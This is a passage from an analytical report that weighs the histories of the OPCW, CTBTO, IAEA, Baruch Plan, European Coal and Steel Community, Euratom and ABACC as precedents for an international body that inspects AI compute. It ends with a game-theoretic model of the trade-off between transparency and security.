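According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), negotiators modelled the OPCW on the IAEA but gave it a stronger founding treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 lets any member request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the other member has no right to refuse. No member requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

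This is more likely because governments find the procedure too risky to use than because the threat of inspection stopped members from cheating. An accuser may have to reveal how it got its information, the inspectors may find nothing, and the suspect can retaliate with a request of its own. Over those years, the United States publicly accused several members of breaking the convention but never requested an inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues' proposal for automatic triggers makes most sense as a response to this record.

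The OPCW's inspectors got their unusual authority in Syria from a bargain between Russia and the United States, and it applied only to that country. In August 2013 a sarin attack in Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people, and the United States threatened to bomb Syria. Russia and the United States then agreed that Syria would join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up those weapons. The OPCW's executive council and the Security Council approved the terms on the same day, including access for inspectors to any suspected site. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and precursors, which left the country by June 2014.

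The staff took more of the initiative the following year. When reports of chlorine attacks appeared, the OPCW's director-general set up a fact-finding mission under his general powers, and the executive council endorsed its work afterwards. The mission could determine whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint UN–OPCW inquiry to identify the attackers. The inquiry blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, including one with sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and Islamic State for others. Russia vetoed its renewal, and it closed in November 2017.

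Britain and its allies proposed letting the OPCW's secretariat identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. They took the proposal to a special session of all the member states, where no country has a veto, and it passed by 82 votes to 24 on 27 June 2018. It needed two-thirds of the votes cast, or 71, with abstentions not counted. Russia, Syria, Iran, China and India were among those that voted against it.

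Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign responsibility, and that the members were in effect amending the convention. A single vote against would have blocked an amendment under the convention's rules. Supporters replied that the convention already requires its members to oversee compliance and deal with violations, and that naming the perpetrator is part of doing so. Both readings are defensible. The supporters prevailed because they had the votes, and in November the members approved a budget for the new work by 99 to 27.

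In 2020 the OPCW's new investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out three chemical attacks in March 2017. A year later, the members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights. By the tests of integration, this was a limited gain in authority. A minority had to accept an investigation it had voted against, and the OPCW could publish a judgement that a permanent member of the Security Council wanted to prevent. It still could not make Syria admit inspectors or hand over suspects. Access improved greatly only after rebels overthrew the government in December 2024 and their new administration invited the OPCW in.

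The OPCW has since started to work on AI, another new task that came without new authority. In March 2026 it published a report on how AI could make harmful chemicals easier to design, and it consults companies and researchers. But it cannot compel a company in San Francisco to show it the results of a model's safety tests, as Sofi (2026) points out in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*.

### A monitoring network without a treaty in force

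The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty will take effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. Nine have not, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The organization the treaty would create, the CTBTO, therefore doesn't legally exist yet. A preparatory commission, which most people call the CTBTO, has built and runs about 90% of the 337 planned monitoring facilities.

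The stations record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and the atmosphere, and radioactive particles and gases. Their data go to a centre in Vienna, whose analysts send the data and lists of events to the governments that signed the treaty. Those governments decide for themselves whether an event was a nuclear test. The network detected all six tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017.

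The organisation has no right to conduct on-site inspections until the treaty is in force, and even then at least 30 of the 51 members of its executive council would have to approve each one. From 2001 the administration of George W. Bush, which opposed the treaty, refused to fund inspection preparations but kept funding the monitoring stations because it considered their data worth paying for.

The tsunami service began after the Indian Ocean disaster of December 2004, which killed about 230,000 people. The network had recorded the earthquake, but its data then went only to the signatories' own data centres. The members allowed a trial with tsunami warning centres in 2005 and made the arrangement permanent the next year. They probably agreed so quickly because no country had to open a secret site or accept a judgement about its behaviour. The service also gives countries with little interest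 in nuclear testing a reason to keep paying.

A provisional compute monitor could start in the same way, by collecting data that governments agree to share and leaving the conclusions to them. Its job would be harder, because a training run sends out no signal comparable to the shock from an underground explosion, which a station in another country can detect. Without inspections or equipment inside data centers, the monitor would miss most of what its members wanted to know.

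### Iran and Saudi Arabia

The IAEA is a busy and capable inspectorate, but it does not know where Iran's most dangerous uranium is because Iran will not let its inspectors look. In 2025, its inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field at over 1,400 facilities, or about ten days per facility, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. They also operated nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

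On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, mainly because Iran had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), the text of an IAEA report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak, describes what followed. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. In September he and Iran's foreign minister signed new inspection procedures in Cairo, but Iran declared them void on 20 November, the day the board passed another resolution on Iran.

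The IAEA (2025) told its board that inspectors had by then returned to many of the undamaged facilities. Iran cited "security reasons" for keeping them out of the three plants that the United States had bombed (Massoud, 2025, *UN nuclear chief says inspectors working in Iran*). A second war began in February 2026. In the autumn inspectors visited only the power station at Bushehr, and in November the IAEA reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

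Before the first war, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. The IAEA does not know how much remains. It also doesn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025 and which inspectors were to visit on the day the bombing began. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) rightly cautions that a failure to verify is a gap in the inspectors' knowledge and does not prove that Iran is building a bomb.

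The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, describes the damage as a loss of "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken record of what material exists and where it has been. A chip registry would be vulnerable in the same way. If inspectors returned to a site after a year's absence and found 90,000 of its 100,000 chips, they could not easily tell whether the owner had scrapped the other 10,000, sold them or moved them to a hidden cluster.

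Enforcement has been no easier than access. Under the IAEA's statute, the board "shall" report non-compliance to the Security Council, but it put this off three times, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). On 9 September 2026 it voted to report Iran, by 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and both have vetoes in the Security Council, so action there is unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Vetoes do not apply to votes on adopting the agenda, and Russia and China lost one such vote at a Council session in October.

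The board's previous referral, in 2006, had much greater consequences. The Security Council imposed sanctions and ordered Iran to follow the Additional Protocol, which it had not ratified. The Council also told Iran to give inspectors more information than the protocol requires, as New Paradigms Forum's *IAEA Legal Standards* notes. These orders considerably increased the IAEA's authority over one state, and were possible because the Council's five permanent members agreed at the time. Iran did not obey all of them, which shows that binding authority does not guarantee access.

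Brundage draws a similar conclusion for AI. He observes that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings about Iran, yet Iran was still bombed. A trusted "IAEA for AI" could establish who has which chips, but it could not tell governments what to do about a country that refused to follow the rules.

The attacks may also make other governments more reluctant to cooperate. Iran has accused the IAEA of helping Israel and the United States, which Grossi strongly denies. By late November 2026, Iran's nuclear chief said the agency could not demand access to bombed sites until it condemned the attacks, according to Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Even if Iran's accusation is false, an accurate list of a state's most important sites could help an attacker choose targets if it leaked from the inspectors. This would be a particular concern for compute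 under the MIRI draft, which allows members to attack AI hardware in some circumstances and gives two governments all of the inspectors' data.

Saudi Arabia shows how states choose which inspection powers to accept. In July 2026 it reached an agreement with the United States that would let it enrich uranium and build reactors with American technology. The agreement doesn't require the Additional Protocol, which allows short-notice inspections at undeclared locations. Critics of the deal stress those inspections, which would matter most if a country had a secret plant. Grossi says a separate arrangement will give the IAEA "very, very similar" powers over enrichment and other sensitive activities (Murphy, 2026, *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers, Grossi says*). He did not give details, and the powers he described concern particular activities.

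The United States could have made the Additional Protocol a condition of the deal. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement depends on suppliers being willing to refuse sales to states without proper regulation, and the Saudi case suggests that a supplier may care more about the sale or the alliance. The IAEA will probably gain some new authority in Saudi Arabia, but only what the Saudi government has agreed to give it.

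### Does the record apply to AI?

Many researchers compare AI with nuclear technology, and many others object. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from one for the other. Critics point out that private companies develop AI, and that it has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect and changes quickly. Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful even when the two things differ, because it can show which policies would fail. This is a good reason to study the IAEA, but it does not justify copying it.

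The OPCW's experience weakens the objection about civilian use, because chemical companies also use some ingredients of chemical weapons to make plastics, medicines and ink. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore bans chemicals according to their intended purpose and requires companies to declare certain ones above set amounts. Before the pandemic, inspectors made about 240 visits a year to industrial sites, most of them private. Governments pass these duties on to companies through national law, and they could do the same for data centres.

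American chemical manufacturers lobbied the US Senate to ratify the convention, partly because it restricted trade in some chemicals with countries that stayed out. Their support makes the trade penalties in Belfield's and Trager and colleagues' designs more credible. But chip owners have more to fear from inspections than most chemical companies did. An inspector can check a chemical plant for a banned substance without learning how the plant makes everything else, whereas checking what a cluster has trained may involve its owner's most valuable data.

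Private ownership also changes who holds the information. Governments built the first nuclear weapons programmes and understood them better than any company did. With AI, developers usually know more than the officials who regulate them, so a government could consent to inspections and still not know whether the inspectors were seeing everything. Counting chips would not reveal, to use Brundage's example, that a company had secretly disabled an important safety feature because it slowed down research.

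Compute is easier to monitor than nuclear material in one respect, because chipmaking is concentrated in a few firms. Brundage expects inspectors could keep track of the ten largest data centres, but would find the top hundred or thousand much harder. The IAEA's experience therefore applies best to a body that monitors a short list of sites above a high compute threshold.

The most serious difference is speed. Six years passed between the discovery of Iraq's programme and the approval of the Additional Protocol, which each state then accepted at its own pace. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, which would mean three to twelve changes in those six years. The OPCW has an easier procedure for updating its lists of controlled chemicals, but its members first added to the list of the most dangerous ones in 2019, 22 years after the convention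 took effect. They did so only after a Novichok nerve agent attack in an English city.

These agencies moved faster when they didn't need every state to ratify a change. The OPCW gained its power to assign blame seven months after the earlier inquiry closed, because a two-thirds majority was enough. If governments want a compute monitor to keep up with AI, they will have to let a majority of members or the staff change some of its rules. The members most likely to be outvoted, who may include the United States and China, will know this when they negotiate the founding treaty.

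The politics of AI also differ from those of nuclear weapons. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz discusses, contrast the NPT with the 1946 Baruch Plan, which would have given an international authority control of all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. In their view, the NPT became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. The United States and China do not clearly share such an interest in AI, and without one they may never agree to the first step from which a monitoring body could grow.

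These three agencies probably make growth look more common than it is, because all three survived. Wasil and colleagues also include the Biological Weapons Convention, which never got an inspectorate and relies on consultation between its members. The Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. Negotiators spent years on a system of inspections, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, citing the risk to confidential information. After half a century, the convention still has no stronger powers.

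Strong powers do not guarantee that an inspection agency will survive. After the Gulf War, the Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, whose inspectors could in principle go anywhere in Iraq at any time. They destroyed more of Iraq's chemical weapons than the war had. Iraq obstructed them, and reports emerged that American intelligence had used their work for its own purposes. They left in December 1998 and never returned. Inspectors from a successor agency worked in Iraq for less than four months before the 2003 invasion, and the Council closed that agency in 2007.

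The American and Russian inspections under the New START treaty also ended, after Russia refused to resume them in 2022. A fair estimate of a compute monitor's prospects would have to count these cases and all the agencies that governments discussed but never created. The surviving agencies are not independent cases either, because the OPCW's designers copied the IAEA and all three depend on many of the same powerful governments.

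## When have inspections come with supranational authority?

A few governments have gone further than the IAEA's members and planned or created institutions that could overrule a state or a company. Most of these cases involve the same six Western European countries in the 1950s. Their Coal and Steel Community could fine a steelmaker, and their nuclear community, Euratom, can still get a court order to enter a plant whose owner has refused inspectors entry. In 1946 the United States had proposed a world authority with much greater powers, but the Soviet Union would not accept it. Argentina and Brazil later began to inspect each other's nuclear sites through a joint agency, but that agency cannot overrule either country.

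### Owning the uranium

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) gave the State Department its most detailed plan. People usually call it the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after the chairmen of the two groups behind it. Barnard and colleagues thought inspections alone would fail, because a country can use much of the same uranium, equipment and expertise for electricity or for bombs. An inspector at a national uranium plant would therefore have to work out what its owner meant to do with the product.

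*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, according to Atomic Archive's extract of the report, and run every plant that could contribute to a weapon. Governments could carry out only the safer activities, under licence. Inspectors who found a uranium mine under national control would therefore know it was illegal, whatever the uranium was for.

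The same approach would solve the hardest technical problem in monitoring compute, which is determining what a cluster's chips are computing. If an international authority owned every cluster above a certain size, any other cluster that large would be a violation regardless of what it was running. But private companies own most of today's large clusters and would presumably fight to keep them, whereas the American government owned the bomb plants it offered to transfer in 1946.

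The consultants also proposed spreading the authority's plants among several countries, so that no single country would be left with all of them if the arrangement collapsed. Their plan relied on "denaturing" nuclear fuel to make it useless for bombs, which turned out to be impossible. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan also depended on transparency and US-Soviet cooperation, with no immediate punishment for violations.

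Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had appointed as his representative, presented a tougher version to the UN on 14 June 1946. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes his changes. Private industry would keep mining and refining. Violators would face swift punishment, possibly an atomic attack, and no country could use its Security Council veto to prevent it. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would keep its bombs until the end.

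This order gave the United States what Zaidi and Dafoe describe as a hidden veto, because it could read the survey and then abandon the plan, having given up very little. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, its uranium and the secrecy of its research, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

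A compute registry would raise the same difficulty. If two rivals began by exchanging complete lists of their data centres, the one with more hidden sites would reveal more, and the other could leave the agreement after reading the list. They could limit this risk by disclosing, say, ten sites each at a time, so that neither revealed many more than the other. That would not help much if one of them had only a dozen important sites.

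Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with disarmament first. States would destroy all their atomic bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, national laws would punish violations, and the veto would remain. In December, ten countries voted for Baruch's plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a Soviet veto.

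Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure had more than enough causes. Stalin had committed himself to a Soviet bomb and opposed foreign inspectors, while many American officials wanted to keep a monopoly they expected to last for years, though the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it where to attack the Soviet Union. Soviet officials also distrusted the proposed authority because the United States and its allies dominated the UN. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any such body to be "in reality, probably… American".

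Baruch's insistence on abolishing the veto probably made little difference. Critics pointed out at the time that if a great power broke the treaty, the only serious sanction would be war, and the other countries could go to war without the Security Council's permission. Some Americans were willing to go to war. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot called on the United States to threaten to bomb the Soviet Union's atomic facilities unless it accepted the Baruch Plan. The Protective Actions in the MIRI draft would make a similar threat part of the treaty.

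A single negotiation between wartime allies who were becoming enemies is too little evidence for broad conclusions. It does show that fear can quickly make a radical plan respectable, since Baruch spoke only ten months after Hiroshima. The governments failed to agree, however, because each feared the other at least as much as it feared the bomb. Hatz finds that AI researchers mostly treat the episode as a warning, although Emery-Xu and colleagues revived the idea of international control in 2024. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) reports no political support even for an AI equivalent of the IAEA, which has far less power than the Atomic Development Authority would have had.

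### The High Authority for coal and steel

France proposed the European Coal and Steel Community in 1950, when Western Europe feared shortages of coal and steel. The Allies controlled West German heavy industry through the International Ruhr Authority, but the United States planned to end most of this oversight. *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community* (2007) explains the French proposal as a way to avoid leaving that industry under sole German control.

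Both governments therefore had an unusual reason to accept a common authority. France would keep some influence it was about to lose, and West Germany would exchange one-sided foreign control for rules that bound everyone. The United States and China are in the opposite position, because each already controls the data centres on its own territory and would be giving up some of that control.

Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg joined them, and the Community began work in 1952. Its treaty gave the High Authority a "supranational character" (CVCE, 1997). The High Authority's nine members could take no instructions from any government. No country could have more than two members, and decisions needed five votes, so the French and German members could not pass a decision on their own.

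The High Authority's decisions bound companies as well as governments. It had to hear a company's side before fining it, and the company could appeal to a court of seven judges. The court could annul a decision if the High Authority had exceeded its powers, ignored the proper procedure or broken the treaty, but it generally could not replace the High Authority's economic judgement with its own. A court for a compute monitor might similarly leave technical findings to the inspectors, but then a company would have little protection against a technical mistake.

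High Authority officials could demand information from companies and check it on site, with the same rights as national tax inspectors. A company that evaded these duties or knowingly gave false information risked a fine of up to 1% of its annual turnover, or up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a cloud company with an annual turnover of $100 billion, those limits would be $1 billion and nearly $14 million a day, high enough that few companies would refuse an inspection.

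The High Authority also had its own income, from a levy of up to 1% of the value of coal and steel production. It collected the levy directly from companies, so a government that disliked a decision could not respond by withholding funds. A 1% levy on a million H100s, at their 2025 price of roughly $31,000 each, would raise about $310 million. That would be enough to pay the IAEA's higher salaries to the 2,300 inspectors that Shavit's lowest threshold requires.

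Governments kept considerable power through a council of ministers, which had to consent to some of the High Authority's major decisions. An ordinary majority in the council normally had to include a country that produced at least a fifth of the Community's coal and steel. A similar rule for compute would strongly favour the United States, because its companies own so much of the world's compute that at most one other country could hold a fifth.

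The High Authority's power proved limited when coal demand fell in the late 1950s. Governments turned to national tax, customs and trade measures and resisted its intervention, according to CVCE's *The ECSC in difficulties*. In 1959 the High Authority asked the ministers to declare a "manifest crisis", which would have let it set production quotas, and they refused. The European Commission, which had taken over the High Authority's work, used this power to limit steel production in 1980, after the ministers agreed. If an institution needs governments' consent to use an emergency power, they may refuse when it most wants to act.

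The Community's existence still made later integration easier. In June 1955 its ministers met at Messina in Sicily and chose a successor to Jean Monnet, the High Authority's first president. Time magazine described the coal and steel pool as about all that remained of the postwar dream of European unity. But the same meeting began the negotiations that led to the European Economic Community (EEC) and Euratom, which shared the older Community's court and assembly.

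Neofunctionalists can reasonably claim part of this as spillover. Coal competed with other sources of energy, so officials at the High Authority had a practical argument for covering those too. But governments wrote the new treaties, and they were more cautious the second time. They agreed to far more common tasks but gave the central executive less independence. In the EEC, the Commission made proposals and ministers took most of the important decisions.

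### The European army

The same six governments also tried to integrate their armies. After the Korean War began in 1950, the United States wanted West German soldiers to help defend Europe. France feared a new German army and proposed putting German units into a European one. In May 1952, the six governments signed a treaty for a European Defence Community, which would have had a common executive, budget and arms programme and shared the Coal and Steel Community's court.

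The treaty also set a limit similar to a compute threshold. A member would have needed the common executive's permission to produce more than 500 grams of nuclear fuel in a year, less than a tenth of the plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb. France was building reactors that would make plutonium, and this limit became one of French officials' objections to the treaty. Opponents also disliked losing control of the army and having to serve with Germans so soon after the war. Britain had declined to join, and the danger seemed less urgent after Stalin's death and the Korean armistice. On 30 August 1954, the French National Assembly voted 319 to 264 to stop considering the treaty.

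Hoffmann's distinction between high and low politics explains this result well. The six countries already shared a court, an ally and a supranational executive for heavy industry, but French deputies would not extend supranational control to soldiers. They also had an alternative in NATO. Within nine months West Germany had joined the alliance with its own army and promised not to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons on its territory. Governments can often get much of the security benefit of a common institution through an alliance, without letting anyone overrule them.

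### Euratom's inspectors

Euratom began work in 1958 with the same six members. It has the strongest civilian inspection powers of any of these institutions, and they remain in force throughout the EU. According to the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), the Community owns all "special fissile materials" subject to its inspections, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium.

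Although Euratom owns the material, whoever lawfully holds it has an unlimited right to use and consume it, provided that they follow the treaty's rules. Euratom therefore cannot take fuel from a law-abiding power station to supply another that needs it more. An international body could similarly hold legal title to every AI chip without changing how companies used them. Title would matter mainly if it came with the right to take the chips back.

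Euratom's Supply Agency has more practical powers, namely the first option on nuclear material produced in member states and, with some exceptions, the exclusive right to sign supply contracts. Power companies have mostly negotiated their own contracts and sent them to the agency to sign. Even in this limited role, the agency learns who is buying what. If a compute monitor had to sign the contract for every large chip purchase, it would have a registry of new chips without having to collect customs records afterwards.

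The Euratom treaty requires nuclear operators to declare the basic technical characteristics of their plants and keep records of the material they use, produce and transport. They also need the European Commission's approval for the methods they use to reprocess spent fuel. The Commission employs the inspectors and consults a country once, before an inspector's first assignment there. After that, the inspector must have access "at all times" to the relevant places, data and people. National officials may accompany inspectors but may not delay them.

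If someone refuses to let inspectors in, the Commission applies to the president of the EU's Court of Justice for an order, and the president must decide within three days. When waiting would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the president's approval immediately afterwards. The national authorities must then ensure that the inspectors get access. The IAEA, by contrast, can only report a refusal and leave the response to governments.

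A three-day wait for a judge's decision would be short enough to enforce some limits on AI training but too long for others. In that time, a site with 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would perform about 10²⁵ FLOP. This is a tenth of a 10²⁶ FLOP run, so inspectors could still arrive in time to stop it. Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the site could complete ten forbidden runs. A body enforcing the lower limit would therefore depend on the emergency power, and a judge would usually review its decision only after inspectors had entered.

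When a company breaks the rules, the Commission can issue a warning, withdraw financial or technical help, put the company under outside administration for up to four months, or take away some or all of its nuclear material. The Commission and the national government must agree on who will administer the company. In 1990 the Commission imposed administration on Advanced Nuclear Fuels, a German company that had mistakenly sent enriched uranium to the United States, and the court upheld the decision in 1993. A compute monitor with the same power could run a suspect data centre's security while customers continued to use the chips.

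Appeals normally suspend these sanctions, but the court can order immediate enforcement. Suspending sanctions during an appeal would be too risky for compute. When a government itself ignores a deadline to end a violation, the Commission or another member state can take it to court without the preliminary stages that EU law usually requires.

Euratom's powers came almost entirely from its founding treaty. Any change to the procedures for applying safeguards needs a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of every member government. Euratom is therefore good evidence that states can create supranational inspections, but not that inspections gain supranational powers over time.

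### What France kept out

Monnet and his supporters wanted Euratom to be exclusively peaceful. If the Community owned all fissile material and inspected every use of it, no member could secretly build a bomb. But France had already begun secret work on nuclear weapons, and many of its politicians would not accept a treaty that ended it. In July 1956 the government assured the National Assembly that Euratom would leave France free to develop nuclear weapons, and France tested its first bomb in February 1960.

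The Euratom Treaty settled the conflict by exempting defence material from inspection while it is being specially processed for defence use, and afterwards while it is in a military establishment under an operational plan. Euratom doesn't own this material either, because it owns only material subject to inspection.

Read literally, the exclusion is fairly narrow. It depends on what is happening to the material and where it is, so a government cannot exempt an ordinary fuel plant just by saying that the military may use its product. The Court of Justice later gave defence a broader exemption from other parts of the treaty. In a 2005 case about the disposal of a British naval training reactor, it held that the treaty's health and safety rules did not apply to military installations.

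A similar clause for AI might cover chips only until they entered a military site. It would work less well for chips than for nuclear fuel, because fuel needs special processing before it can go into a bomb, whereas a government could use a commercial cluster for military work at night without modifying or moving the chips. Inspectors would have to either exclude any cluster sometimes used for secret work, which could be most of the important ones, or inspect clusters that held military secrets.

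National reactor programmes limited Euratom's other work. France first favoured natural-uranium reactors because they produced plutonium and did not depend on American fuel, while West Germany mainly chose American designs that needed enriched uranium. Companies had to tell the Commission about large investments three months before signing the first contracts, but the Commission could only discuss the plans and give its views. Joint research programmes needed unanimous approval. By the late 1960s the members could no longer agree on a multi-year programme and relied on annual ones.

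France also tried to bypass the Supply Agency. The treaty allowed ministers to confirm or replace the supply rules after seven years, and they did neither. France then made contracts without the agency, arguing that the rules had lapsed. In 1971 the Court of Justice ruled that they were still in force and that France had broken them. The ruling bound one of the Community's most powerful members, but the agency never became the central buyer that the treaty describes.

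Euratom ended up with strong inspections but a weak industrial policy. Its members accepted intrusive checks on civil nuclear material, but kept their weapons and their choice of reactors. Genschel and Jachtenfuchs's theory of core state powers fits this better than a general claim that states resist binding authority.

### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil were regional rivals, and by the 1980s both had uranium enrichment plants that were closed to international inspectors. In 1991 they created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), through which each country's inspectors now visit the other's nuclear sites. A separate agreement between the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA also gives the IAEA access to sites in both countries.

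ABACC is not a supranational authority. Argentina and Brazil each appoint two of the four members of its governing commission, so neither can outvote the other. ABACC has no court and cannot fine companies. If one country seriously breaks the agreement, the other may suspend or end it and inform the United Nations and the Organization of American States. The main deterrent is the loss of the other country's trust.

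The order of events suggests that cooperation led to the inspections. In 1979 Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay settled a dispute over dams on the Paraná River, and in 1980 Argentina and Brazil signed a nuclear cooperation agreement, while both still had military governments. Their civilian presidents expanded trade from 1986 and visited each other's enrichment plants from 1987. In March 1991 the two countries signed the treaty that founded Mercosur, a trade bloc with Paraguay and Uruguay, four months before the agreement that created ABACC.

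Inspections may later have helped bring Argentina and Brazil into the NPT, which they joined in 1995 and 1998 after long rejecting it as discriminatory. Each probably found it easier to accept international obligations once it had a reliable view of the other's programme. But both also wanted better access to foreign technology, and elected governments had less interest in a secret bomb, so ABACC was only part of the reason. ABACC contributed little to Mercosur's development, and its own job is much the same as in 1991.

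The two countries' agreement with the IAEA includes special procedures for nuclear material in submarine reactors, which Brazil's navy has wanted since the 1970s. Even in this unusually friendly arrangement, military use needs separate terms, and Brazil has been negotiating the details with the IAEA.

### Which conditions mattered?

| Case | Prior trust | Outside security guarantee | Economic gain | Shared court | Result |
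|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Low and falling | None | Uncertain | None with binding power over both | No agreement |
| Coal and Steel Community | Low between France and West Germany | American troops and NATO | Large and immediate | Created with the Community | Binding powers over firms and states |
| European Defence Community | Higher, but few in France trusted a German army | American troops and NATO | Small | Planned | France rejected it |
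| Euratom | Fairly high | American troops and NATO | Cheap nuclear power, as members hoped | Yes | Binding powers over civil material |
| ABACC | Built up over about a decade | None of much weight | Trade and access to technology | No | Mutual inspections, no power to overrule a state |

Supranational authority did not require high trust. France backed the Coal and Steel Community largely because it did not trust West Germany. Trust mattered more for ABACC, which had no court or outside protector to rely on if one side cheated.

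The American security guarantee probably made the European institutions much less risky. If the High Authority had misjudged the German steel industry, France would have lost money, but American troops would still have defended it against an invasion. The United States provided this protection without submitting its own steelworks to the High Authority. The guarantee was not enough to ensure that such institutions succeeded, since the plan for a European army failed despite it.

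Economic gain distinguishes the successful European cases from the failed one fairly well. Steelmakers could expect a larger market, whereas a European army offered no economic gain. But the Defence Community also threatened national control far more than the other two did, so these cases cannot show which difference was decisive.

Every case of binding authority came with a shared court, but it would be misleading to call the court a cause, because governments create one only when they want binding rules. Euratom's founders, however, could use an existing court, so they did not have to agree on judges, procedures and the effect of judgments while they were arguing about plutonium.

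These cases are too few and too closely related for firm conclusions. Three of the five involve the same six governments within a decade, and all three depended on American support.

### The United States, China and their allies

None of the four conditions clearly holds between the United States and China. Their governments have agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel, but they have nothing like the decade of reciprocal visits and agreements that preceded ABACC. No third country is strong enough to protect either from the other. Their nuclear weapons provide some of the same reassurance, since neither could expect to invade the other safely. But Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country can reliably retaliate, whereas there is no obvious point at which the value of AI levels off. Nuclear deterrence would not reassure a government that had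 obeyed a compute limit and then fallen far behind in AI.

The United States and China could both gain economically from cooperating on chips, but American export controls are meant to deny China some of that gain. The two countries also share no court that could order inspectors into a data centre. Neither accepts the general compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and American objections to new appointments have prevented the World Trade Organization's appeals body from hearing cases since 2019.

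If the United States and China agree to inspections, ABACC is a much better model than Euratom. Each country could send inspectors to the other's declared sites through a small joint agency that would report to both governments but could not overrule either. Argentina and Brazil had an advantage because neither had nuclear weapons or was far ahead of the other. The United States would be opening a larger industry to inspection, while China might be revealing a less visible one.

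The conditions for supranational inspection are best within the EU. Its members have close economic ties, most belong to NATO, and their national authorities already enforce the orders of a shared court. They could give a compute inspectorate powers like Euratom's without creating new legal mechanisms. European companies own few of the largest clusters, but Euratom inspects installations by location, so a similar body could enter an American company's data centre in Ireland, though not one in Texas.

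A wider group of American allies would have the security ties and the economic incentive, because members would want reliable access to chips. But it would have no shared court with binding power over the United States. In postwar Europe the United States protected the members without being inspected itself, whereas in an allied compute body it would also be the leading chip designer and own most of the sites. Its allies could hardly threaten to punish it, so they would probably end up with common standards and inspections that any government, especially the American one, could refuse.

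## Can inspectors verify compute use without learning state secrets?

Even a government that intends to comply with a training limit has a good reason to refuse inspectors. While checking whether a data centre has exceeded the limit, they might also learn how a company trains its models or how many chips an intelligence agency uses. States would probably accept more monitoring if inspectors could establish compliance and learn nothing else. Engineers have partial solutions, several borrowed from nuclear and chemical inspections, but nobody has shown that they would work on a large cluster whose owner was trying to cheat.

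### The transparency-security trade-off

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rivals seldom agree to forgo a weapon because inspectors checking compliance would also see things that would help their own government in a war or an arms race. They call this the transparency-security trade-off. It can prevent an agreement even when both sides would save money and each could prove it was keeping its word by letting the other look.

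In their model, a state decides in each period whether to arm in secret. Arming costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it succeeds, the rival finds out at once. If it fails, the rival detects the attempt with probability τ, which rises as inspectors see more. A state caught arming loses its share of the savings from the agreement, which is at most S. Let G be its gain from succeeding. Leaving aside the discounting of future gains, an agreement can deter it from cheating if

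(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the chance of discovery multiplied by the loss, and the right side is the expected profit from cheating. If λ is 0.1, k is 1, S is 10 and G is 60, inspectors must detect at least 44% of failed attempts. If G rises to 80, they must detect at least 67%.

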